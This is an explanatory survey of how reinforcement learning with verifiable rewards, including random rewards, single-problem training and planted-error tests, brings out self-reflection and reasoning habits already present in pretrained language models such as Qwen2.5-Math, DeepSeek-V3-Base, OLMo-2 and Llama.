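# How weak reward signals bring out reasoning behaviours already present in pretrained language models

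## Base models, reinforcement learning and weak training signals

To train a language model to solve mathematics problems, developers commonly finish with reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and each update makes the responses that passed more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded responses at random instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba built for mathematics, still gained 21.4 percentage points on a standard benchmark, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

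Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must come from somewhere else, most likely from abilities the model had before reinforcement learning began. This raises the question of how much of the improvement from correct rewards also comes from abilities the model already had.

### The base model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters to make the actual next token at each position slightly more likely. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the training text of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens. Many developers add a late stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller, curated mixture rich in mathematics, code and task data. The base model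 is the model produced by these stages, before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

A base model defines a probability distribution over responses to a problem. To generate a response, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the response ends, so a second run on the same problem usually produces a different text. Some responses to a geometry question use algebra, some contain Python, some recheck a step, and many are wrong.

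A behaviour can be present in this distribution but too rare to notice. If 1 response in 100 contains a recheck, someone who reads five responses has a 95 per cent chance of seeing none. Training involves many more samples. Shao and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 64 problems at every step, and at the same rate about ten of those 1,024 responses would contain a recheck.

### One step of reinforcement learning

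Most experiments on weak rewards use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Each training step starts with a problem whose answer is known. The model produces a group of responses (rollouts). A checking program extracts the final answer from each rollout and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on the working. The training algorithm then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than its group. Finally, it adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of a rollout with a positive advantage become more probable in their context, and those of a rollout with a negative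 advantage become less probable. The next step samples from the updated model.

The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which came out with the model DeepSeekMath in 2024. Earlier methods train a second network to estimate how good a response ought to be. GRPO, in the account of *Tricks or Traps?* (2025), does without that network and uses the group itself as the yardstick. If the rewards in a group have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, a rollout with reward *r* has the advantage

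$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

In a group of eight rollouts where three earned a reward of 1 and five earned 0, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each of the three successful rollouts has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each of the other five has an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group.

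If only one of the eight rollouts had earned a 1, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so the formula reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all eight rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is an obstacle on hard problems, where every rollout fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses it by having a teacher guide the model on a few selected problems until some rollouts succeed.

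GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Training therefore strengthens everything in a successful rollout, including any mistaken steps. It also strengthens habits of style. If the successful rollouts happen to contain Python, the model becomes more likely to write Python, whether or not the code helped.

Correctness can enter the formula only through the rewards. If the three correct rollouts in the worked example had been chosen for reward at random, the mean, the standard deviation and the advantages would have been the same.

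Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards do not favour correct responses, even when a model gets most answers right. Suppose six of the eight rollouts are correct and a coin toss decides each reward. Because the coin ignores the answers, the rewarded and penalised rollouts are both three-quarters correct on average, and every rollout's expected advantage is zero. GRPO also clips large changes in token probability. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction (20 per cent in these runs) from its value at sampling, the update stops pushing it further in that direction.

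### Training signals in order of information

A reward that can only be 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and a full bit only when the two outcomes are equally likely. Pretraining gets a signal from every token, whereas RLVR gets one number at the end of a response that may be thousands of tokens long. Thinking Machines calculates that training on about 10,000 problems with 32 samples each yields at most 320,000 bits, and that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on 5.3 million responses, received at most 5.3 million bits. For comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 was pretrained on roughly ten trillion tokens.

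Such figures do not quite show that reinforcement learning can only bring out what the base model already does, because five million bits is about the size of a novel in plain text and might hold a good deal of skill. Some people do draw that conclusion, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) sets out their argument as a puzzle, given how well reinforcement learning works. Sampling sets a tighter limit, since a reward can act only on responses that the model has produced.

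What matters for the coin-toss result is a narrower quantity, the information that a reward carries *about correctness*. A fair coin produces a full bit of randomness per toss and none of it concerns the answer. Gupta and Joshi use a convenient measure for this, which they call J:

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

Here ρ⁺ is the share of wrong responses that get a reward, and ρ⁻ is the share of correct responses that don't. A perfect checker has J = 1. Subtracting the group mean removes the reward that right and wrong responses have in common, and J scales the rest. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor. The common training signals rank roughly as follows, from most to least informative.

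**A verified answer.** J is close to 1 but rarely equal to it. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes errors in the stored answer from faults in the program that compares answers. For example, the program may reject "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". One rule-based checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 10.4 per cent of correct responses on a standard benchmark and accepted no wrong ones, which puts J at about 0.9.

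Majority voting provides a training signal without anyone supplying an answer. In Shao and colleagues' version, the model answers each problem 64 times before training, and its most common answer becomes the label. This works because more frequent answers are more likely to be correct. In the samples that *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses, frequent answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between were uncertain. The rewards can also be much more accurate than the labels, because a wrong response rarely matches a wrong label and so still correctly receives a reward of 0. Gupta and Joshi cite a run that began with 37 per cent of majority labels correct but 92 per cent of rewards correct.

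**One labelled problem.** Each reward is as accurate as a verified answer, but the answer to a single question is the only outside information in the whole run. This signal ranks below the majority vote only if outside information is counted over the whole training set. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) nevertheless reports that training on one problem matched training on thousands.

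A **format reward** gives a response 1 if it contains a non-empty `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that marks a final answer, regardless of what is inside. This reward carries a little information about correctness. If the benchmark's checker reads only boxed answers, every response without a box fails, and J equals the share of failing responses that have no box. Once the model boxes every answer, all the rewards in a group are equal, so both J and the advantages fall to zero.

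With random rewards from a fair coin, half of the wrong responses receive a reward and half of the correct ones do not, so J = 1 − ½ − ½ = 0. J is also 0 for a biased coin that gives a reward with probability γ, because ρ⁺ = γ and ρ⁻ = 1 − γ.

If the reward is for matching a *wrong* label, a correct response never earns it, so ρ⁻ is 1 and J is negative whenever some wrong response matches the label. The reward still carries information about correctness, because it is negatively correlated with it. Shao and colleagues call random and wrong-label rewards "spurious", meaning they have little, no or negative correlation with the right answer.

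Gupta and Joshi report a theoretical analysis in which a model learns when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and collapses when J is negative. Random rewards make J zero, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B should have drifted when trained on them. It gained 21 points instead, which shows that J leaves out something that affects training. The survey suggests that a strong tendency already in the model can override the effect of J.

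### Measuring what was already there

A **latent behaviour** is a way of responding that the base model already produces at some measurable rate. Researchers can measure this rate by sampling many responses from the base model and counting those that show the behaviour. The method can be crude. For example, Shao and colleagues measured the use of Python by searching responses for the string "python". **Elicitation** raises the rate of a latent behaviour, while **acquisition** adds a skill that the base model lacked.

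A language model gives practically every string of tokens a probability above zero, so a claim that a base model lacks some response always means that the response is absent within some number of samples. The standard measure that fixes this number is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled responses to a problem is correct. When *k* = 1, it is ordinary accuracy, or pass@1.

Drawing exactly *k* responses and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead draw a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* from the *n* includes at least one of them, a formula that *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives as

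$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the problems in the test. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 100 samples. Its pass@1 is 0.02, its pass@10 about 0.19, and its pass@64 about 0.87. By the first figure the model can hardly do the problem at all, and by the last it nearly always can, given enough attempts.

This is why pass@k is relevant to what the base model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as within a model's reach if any of *k* samples solves it, so training that adds reasoning ability should bring more problems within reach. *What Broke & Why* (2026) offers a rule of thumb based on this idea. A method that raises pass@1 but lowers pass@64 has sharpened the model, while one that raises both has expanded it.

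At moderate *k*, the rule counts too many gains as acquisition. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 samples before training and once in 20 afterwards. Its pass@64 rises from 6 to 96 per cent, which looks like acquisition, but the base model could already solve the problem and would have done so about 64 per cent of the time at *k* = 1,024. Evidence of acquisition therefore requires a large *k*, and some studies use values of 256 or 1,024.

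Lucky guesses become a problem when *k* is large, because a checker that looks only at final answers will accept them. On a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, blind guessing succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the same rate as in the example. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* addresses this with manual checks of the reasoning and tests on programming tasks, where guesses rarely pass.

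Repetition further blurs the line between elicitation and acquisition. Training might raise each of two habits from 1 response in 1,000 to 1 in 10. If the habits are independent, a solution that needs both would go from one in a million samples to one in a hundred. One can call that eliciting two habits or acquiring one skill. Experiments are easier to compare using the measured quantities, which are the rate before training and the number of samples, *k*, at which the base model catches up with the trained one.

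### The benchmarks

The results mostly come from four sets of problems. MATH-500 is a standard selection of 500 problems from the larger MATH collection, whose subjects include algebra and number theory. AMC takes its problems from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 each contain the 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest with answers from 0 to 999.

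One problem is worth 0.2 points on MATH-500, so the 21.4-point gain from coin-toss rewards means 107 more problems solved. On AIME one problem is worth 3.3 points, so Shao and colleagues average eight attempts there, as they do on AMC. The AIME 2025 questions are also newer than the training data of every model in their study, while the other three sets were public earlier.

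## Self-reflection in models before reinforcement learning

In January 2025 DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on teaching a model to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The company trained the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base without the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for placing the reasoning inside the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

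The responses also grew longer, and more of them reconsidered a step or tried a second method. At one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more common, which the report describes as an "aha moment". In its example, an intermediate version of the model was working on a problem about the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After several lines of algebra it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started the derivation again. DeepSeek presents self-reflection and verification as patterns that emerged through reinforcement learning, without anyone teaching them to the model.

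The report gives evidence that these patterns became more common during training, but determining whether DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced them requires samples from that base model.

### Reflection in base models

Within weeks, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) took such samples from several smaller models in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They used 500 questions from the MATH training set, spread evenly over its five difficulty levels. Each model answered every question eight times at each of ten temperatures (settings that control how often sampling picks less likely tokens), giving 40,000 responses per model. They searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck", "rethink" and "let's try again". Three Qwen2.5 models, Microsoft's Rho-Math-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B all produced such phrases before any reinforcement learning. They found none in the responses from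 Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta.

R1-Zero was not trained from any of these models, so for a second paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the same team tested its actual base model, the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base. They also made detection stricter by counting self-reflection only when two methods both detected it. The first method searched for 15 words and phrases, including "re-evaluate", "double-check" and "think again". The list left out "wait" and "try again" because they often appeared in text without reflection. For the second method, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read each response and judged whether it revisited the solution, questioned an assumption or considered another approach.

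The keyword search and GPT-4o-mini each made errors that the other could catch. One response described a procedure in which the solver should increase a number *k* "and check again", and the keyword search counted this ordinary step as reflection. GPT-4o-mini mistook a plain search through multiples of 4 for rechecking the answer.

Nearly all the base models showed some self-reflection, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, and this time the Llama model did too, mostly with the phrase "think again". Different families favoured different phrases, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences in pretraining data. Their count is generous because it includes every question where at least one of eight responses contains reflection. A model that reflected in only 1 response in 50 would be counted as reflecting on about 15 per cent of the questions.

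*From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous self-reflection in only about 0.6 per cent of a pretrained model's attempts at MATH-500. If DeepSeek-V3-Base reflected at the same rate, about three of the 512 rollouts in a single R1-Zero training step would still have contained self-reflection that the rewards could reinforce.

So reflection did not first appear during R1-Zero's training, although Liu and colleagues found more of it in R1-Zero than in the base model. They are more sceptical of DeepSeek's view that the responses grew longer because the model was learning to think for longer. The average correct response went from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average incorrect one from 1,039 to 8,206. Part of this growth may come from the GRPO formula, which divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If two wrong rollouts have the same negative advantage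 and one is ten times as long, each of its tokens receives a tenth of the penalty. Training then discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. In the earlier study, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 problems and found that the number of reflective phrases did not rise and fall with response length.

### Phrases, checks and corrections

Discussions of the aha moment often don't distinguish between reflective phrases, checks and corrections. A reflective phrase is wording such as "let me double-check". A check compares an earlier step with something that could show it to be wrong, for instance by substituting an answer back into the equation. A correction is a check that finds an error and leads the model to fix it.

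DeepSeek's example contains the phrase "Wait, wait", but the lines printed in the report show no correction. The algebra before the phrase is valid, and the new derivation begins by repeating that algebra. Liu and colleagues print a similar response from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Answering a question about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows. It had not yet written a wrong formula that needed correcting.

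Counting keywords such as "recheck" shows how often a model uses them, but not whether it then finds an error, copies out its earlier line or changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The count also misses any check that the model makes without announcing it. Some researchers therefore combine keyword counts with a judgement of what the response does. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), for example, uses GPT-4o to identify backtracking and verification. The reflection-word counts from training on a single problem have the same limitations.

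In their first study, Liu and colleagues read individual responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that reflection either confirmed a correct answer, fixed a wrong one, introduced an error into a correct one, or repeated without reaching a valid answer. They call the last two outcomes "superficial self-reflection". In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases occurred in responses whose final answer was wrong. A model that reflects more on hard problems would show the same pattern, so this alone does not show that reflection is useless.

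For R1-Zero, they controlled for differences between problems. They took the questions on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection to the same question. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This is better evidence, but it still doesn't measure what reflection does, because the model may reflect when its first attempt has gone wrong. Reflection could then correct many errors even if both groups of responses were equally accurate. To separate the effect of reflection from that of the earlier error, an experimenter has to know what error is present before the reflection starts.

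### Planted errors across pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) controlled the error by inserting it deliberately. It tested 40 saved copies, or checkpoints, of OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The tested checkpoints had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters, and all came from before any reinforcement learning.

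For most tasks, the researchers had GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 introduce a small arithmetic or logical mistake into a correct worked solution, so that it led to a wrong answer. They then added "Wait," to the end and let the checkpoint continue. If it reached the right answer, it had got past the planted error. Essential AI calls this situational reflection, because the mistake comes from another source. In the self-reflection version, each checkpoint continued from its own wrong solution, on questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed. The six datasets covered school arithmetic, code, logic and general knowledge.

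In the 240 pairings of 40 checkpoints with six datasets, the checkpoint overcame at least one planted error in 231 and at least one of its own errors in 154, or 64 per cent. A single success is easy to achieve, since the altered version of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, has 9,070 items. It is more informative that accuracy on planted errors rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the datasets. Reflection also appeared early in pretraining. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." after training on only 198 billion tokens.

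A model can reach the right answer without noticing the mistake, by ignoring the planted solution and solving the problem from scratch. Essential AI counts such cases as "implicit" reflection, which is a loose use of the word. It measured explicit reflection separately, using DeepSeek-V3 to flag outputs that acknowledged and addressed an error. Human labels on three datasets showed that at least 95 per cent of the flags were correct, but that the method missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the true cases. On GSM8K, the share of problems that models solved with explicit reflection was strongly correlated with compute (0.86), while the share they solved without it showed almost no correlation (0.01).

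The results were different when the models had to correct their own errors. On GSM8K, the rate of explicit reflection again rose with pretraining compute (correlation 0.75), but accuracy was only weakly correlated with compute (0.26). With more pretraining, the models acknowledged their errors much more often but became only slightly better at correcting them. This is partly because the test used questions that every checkpoint had already failed.

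The word "Wait," hands the model a reflective phrase, so Essential AI also tested what the word contributes. In one condition it added nothing to the faulty solution, and in another it added "Wait, I made a mistake". Checkpoints overcame some errors even with no prompt at all. Accuracy after a plain "Wait," fitted a simple mixture:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1 - e) \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

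Here *e* is the share of outputs that explicitly acknowledge an error, acc<sub>mistake</sub> is the accuracy after the full admission, and acc<sub>none</sub> is the accuracy without a prompt or any mention of an error. If *e* were 0.4 and the two accuracies were 60 and 20 per cent, a plain "Wait," would give 36 per cent. Once a checkpoint acknowledged an error, it did about as well as if someone had told it about the error.

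This suggests that pretrained models can often correct a mistake that they would not have looked for unprompted. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports something similar after placing the same error either in outside text or in the model's own output. The models often corrected the error in outside text but not in their own output, a "blind spot" that averaged 64.5 per cent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3 per cent across fourteen open models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

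### The same training on Qwen and Llama

Early signs of reflection matter more if they affect what reinforcement learning can achieve. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

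The training used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, and ran for 250 steps with four rollouts per problem. A correct answer received a reward of 1, and correct formatting added a bonus of 0.1. Both models began with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60 per cent and Llama at about 30 per cent.

To explain the gap, the researchers looked at four behaviours. Verification is checking a result against what the problem requires. Backtracking is explicitly abandoning an approach after finding that it fails. Subgoal setting is breaking the problem into intermediate targets, and backward chaining is working back from the desired result to the given numbers. They used GPT-4o-mini to count how often each behaviour occurred in a response.

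Before training, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four behaviours at substantially higher rates than Llama-3.2-3B, and at higher rates than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times its size but still did little backtracking. During training, Qwen's verification and backtracking increased as its score rose, with a marked change at around step 30, while Llama-3.2-3B showed little of either throughout.

Later in the run, Qwen's behaviour changed again. It wrote fewer remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and instead tried one combination after another until one worked. A keyword count would have shown less reflection, even though the model was still testing candidates.

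The two models come from different companies and differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show that these behaviours caused the gap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore put the behaviours into Llama before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. They instructed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work through 1,200 Countdown problems using only certain behaviours. One set of solutions used backtracking alone, three combined it with one other behaviour, and a fifth used all four. They fine-tuned the base model on 1,000 solutions from a set, going over them five times, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

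After priming, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. Priming also makes responses longer, and the extra length alone might have helped. Two control sets tested this, one with empty reasoning and one with placeholder tokens matched in length to the real solutions. Llama's performance stayed at roughly 30 to 35 per cent with either. Empty reasoning harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

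When the priming examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama on a version of the four-behaviour set in which every solution showed the behaviours but failed to solve the problem. They then trained it with the ordinary reward for correct answers, and it performed as well as when they had first fine-tuned it on correct solutions.

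Llama therefore did not need examples of successful solutions. It learned from Claude's text to try a combination, compare the result with the target and discard the combination if it failed. During reinforcement learning, the verified reward could then reinforce the attempts in which this procedure succeeded.

Wrong examples can prepare a model for training on accurate rewards, but the experiment did not test inaccurate ones, such as the random rewards that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. A failed Countdown solution may also contain correct arithmetic and a dozen sound comparisons before it goes wrong, so it can still teach a model a good deal about how to search. Countdown consists largely of trying and checking, which makes it a favourable test for backtracking.

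The researchers then tried ordinary mathematical text instead of examples specific to Countdown. They sampled 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages, and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent. From OpenWebMath they made one training set rich in the four behaviours and another with almost none. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each set. After further pretraining on the first set, followed by reinforcement learning, Llama reached a score comparable to Qwen's. With the second set, it improved only a little. The rewriting instructions for the first set explicitly asked for the behaviours, so a Qwen model helped supply them.

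In Llama, 250 steps of reinforcement learning did not produce the behaviours at a useful rate, but training on a small amount of text did. Qwen did not need this extra training because its earlier training had already made the behaviours common.

### How often reflection corrects an error

Even when a base model already reflects on its answers, reinforcement learning might improve the quality of that reflection. Liu and colleagues suggest in their first study that training turns superficial reflection into effective reflection. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, and for the first 88 steps the model mainly learned to format its answers and finish within the length limit. It then began to retry more and earn more rewards for correct answers.

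Later studies find that trained reasoning models rarely correct an answer once they have given it. *First Try Matters* (2025) defines reflection as everything after the first candidate answer and finds that it mostly repeats or justifies that answer. Better first answers account for most of the improvement in accuracy. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined the same stage in DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers, all through changes to formatting. QwQ corrected none and made three correct answers incorrect.

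Both studies leave out corrections that a model makes during its first attempt, because these are already part of the first answer. *FoE* (2026) tested this stage by inserting text that told the model it had made an error. During the first solution, 67.1 per cent of the reactions were true corrections and 32.4 per cent were fake ones, in which the model changed its wording but kept the faulty logic. During later solutions, 64.2 per cent were fake and in another 31.1 per cent the model refused to change anything, which leaves about 5 per cent for true corrections. Because the researchers supplied the warning, these figures do not show how often models notice errors without a hint.

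d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed unprompted behaviour during training. In more than a million responses, from hundreds of checkpoints, they looked for places where a model changed its reasoning strategy midway. Such shifts were rare, did not become more frequent with training and seldom improved accuracy. This is compatible with DeepSeek's observation about "wait", because a model can use the word more often without changing its approach more often. When the researchers triggered a shift themselves at moments of high uncertainty, accuracy did reliably improve.

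Checking is harder to isolate than correction. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers planted one error in a chain of arithmetic or algebra and asked Qwen-3-4B-Instruct for the earliest incorrect step. The model often named the exact step and sometimes a later one, so it could do real checking when asked. But a written check may not affect the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls such steps "decorative" and describes cases in which a model verified a step in its text, ignored the result and answered wrongly.

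### Learning how to reflect or when to

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the lists of numbers it uses to represent each token as it processes text. A steering vector is a direction in the space of these numbers, and adding it to the activations while the model writes can make a behaviour more or less common. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), adding such vectors made two reasoning models backtrack and express uncertainty more often on 50 new tasks, and subtracting the vectors made both behaviours less common.

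*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses steering to separate how a model carries out reasoning steps from when it uses them. The method finds a set of vectors in the base model, each of which produces one kind of reasoning step. A classifier then selects the next kind of step from the activations of a reasoning model and switches on the matching vector, while the base model writes every token. If this combined system performs like the reasoning model, then training mainly taught the reasoning model when to use abilities that the base model already had.

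The title gives the paper's conclusion, but the division it draws is less clean because of how the vectors were made. The researchers ran the reasoning model's responses through the base model and located the tokens on which the two disagreed. They then adjusted the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. Some of the "how" could therefore have come from the reasoning model, although a single vector per kind of step cannot carry much detail, which weakens this objection.

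In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) identified a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. They added it to the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the same model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning text. The fine-tuned model began to backtrack, but the base model did not when they added the same direction to its activations.

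Switching the direction on did not make the base model backtrack, which suggests that the model lacked more than the timing. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning built a new mechanism around an existing representation. A base model can therefore contain an ingredient of backtracking and still need more than one added vector to do it. The fine-tuning trained the model to imitate another model's written reasoning, so the finding does not show whether reinforcement learning also builds such mechanisms.

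## Training on one problem, and with no reward at all

Shrinking the training set limits what reinforcement learning can teach a model. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Yiping Wang and colleagues shrank it to a single problem. If a model trained this way improves on hundreds of other problems, it cannot have learned their mathematics from the training set.

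They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller version of the model that improved under random rewards. They copied one problem 128 times to fill a training batch and sampled eight responses to each copy, so every step contained 1,024 attempts at the same problem. Training ran for up to 2,000 steps. For comparison, they trained the same model on 1,209 problems from a public collection.

Training on a single geometry problem about a circle raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, the same score it reached with all 1,209 problems. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 17.6 to 35.7 per cent, compared with 35.9 with the full set. The six are the four described earlier plus Minerva Math (272 university science problems) and OlympiadBench (675 contest problems). Training on an algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail, which the team studied in most detail,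 raised the MATH-500 score to 72.8 per cent and the average to 35.0.

The exact tie on MATH-500 is partly chance. The team saved a copy of the model every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on the test benchmarks, which slightly inflates every run's score. The untrained model also scored 36.0 in one numerical format and 39.6 in another. Differences of two or three points therefore mean little, but a gain of 37 points is far too large for either effect to explain.

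### A problem the model could nearly solve

In the sail problem, the pressure *P* of the wind varies jointly with the sail's area *A* and the cube of the wind's velocity *V*. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The solver must find the velocity at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds:

$$P = kAV^3, \qquad k = \frac{4}{2 \times 8^3} = \frac{1}{256}, \qquad V = \sqrt[3]{\frac{32 \times 256}{4}} = \sqrt[3]{2048} \approx 12.70$$

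The label in the dataset is 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

The base model could already do most of this. In 128 samples, it usually reached the cube root but gave varying values for it. It answered "12.7" or "12.70" in 57.8 per cent of the samples and "12.8", the label, in 6.3 per cent, so a check against the label would have rejected most of its good answers.

To choose the problem, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 for 500 steps, then ranked them by how much its accuracy on each had varied. The sail problem came first and the circle problem thirteenth. This selection used every label in the set, which would be a serious objection if the choice of problem had mattered more. Training on the problems ranked 605th, 1,201st and 1,209th (the last), one at a time, brought MATH-500 accuracy to 71.8, 71.4 and 72.2 per cent. Two problems gave poor results because the model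 almost never earned a reward on them. One had a wrong label and the other was too hard.

Matching the training problem's subject to the test questions also mattered little. Accuracy on the number theory questions in MATH-500 reached 66.1 per cent after training on one number theory problem and 82.3 per cent after training on one precalculus problem.

### What the gradient can still teach

If responses matched the label at the base model's rate, about 64 of the 1,024 in the first step would match, and about 40 per cent of the groups of eight would contain at least one match. A response that is the only match in its group has an advantage of +2.65, so the update makes the number 12.8 more likely, along with the equation, the substitution, the boxed answer and the token that ends the response.

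These features, apart from the number, are useful on almost any problem, and the base model often failed to produce them. When the researchers gave it the equation (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³, it repeated the question, wrote "Highlight" several times and never reached an answer. After 500 steps of training on the sail problem, the model factorised the equation.

Training the model only on the step it got wrong worked less well than training it on the full problem. When Wang and colleagues used just "Calculate ∛2048", the model scored 65.4 per cent on MATH-500 and averaged 30.0 across six benchmarks, compared with 72.8 and 35.0 for the full problem. Training on the single step was only slightly better than rewarding format alone. The steps the model could already do were therefore an important part of the training. Wang and colleagues suggest that these steps leave more room for different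 lines of reasoning.

### Improvement after the problem is solved

The model's accuracy on the sail problem approached 100 per cent before step 100, but its scores on other problems continued to rise. The team calls this post-saturation generalisation. The MATH-500 scores at several points in the run were:

| Training step | 0 | 20 | 60 | 500 | 1,300 | 1,860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (%) | 36.0 | 53.8 | 69.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 74.0 |

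By step 60 the model had gained 33.8 of its eventual 38.0 points. The six-benchmark average still rose between steps 100 and 1,540, but by only 3.4 points. The circle problem produced a larger late gain of 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

The model improves at this stage even though a group of eight correct responses gives every response an advantage of zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to another part of the training formula, which rewards entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The entropy term keeps the responses varied, so a few of them are still wrong. When only one response in a group is wrong, it has an advantage of −2.65, which pushes the model strongly away from whatever led to the failure. Measurements of the policy gradient, the part of the update that comes from rewards, confirmed that it did not vanish after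 step 100.

The team hypothesises that the solved problem acts as a check on exploration. The entropy term encourages new ways of writing solutions, and the reward penalises those that no longer solve the sail problem. One comparison supports the claim about the entropy term, but the claim about the reward remains a conjecture. Without the entropy term, the model improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature added another 0.8.

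After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts at the sail problem, the model's responses to it started to become incoherent. By step 1,860 the correct calculation appeared among fragments of code and words from several languages. Yet the model's MATH-500 score was at its peak of 74.0 per cent, and its responses to test questions remained readable. On the cubic equation above, it tried the rational root theorem, a method it had not used at step 1,300.

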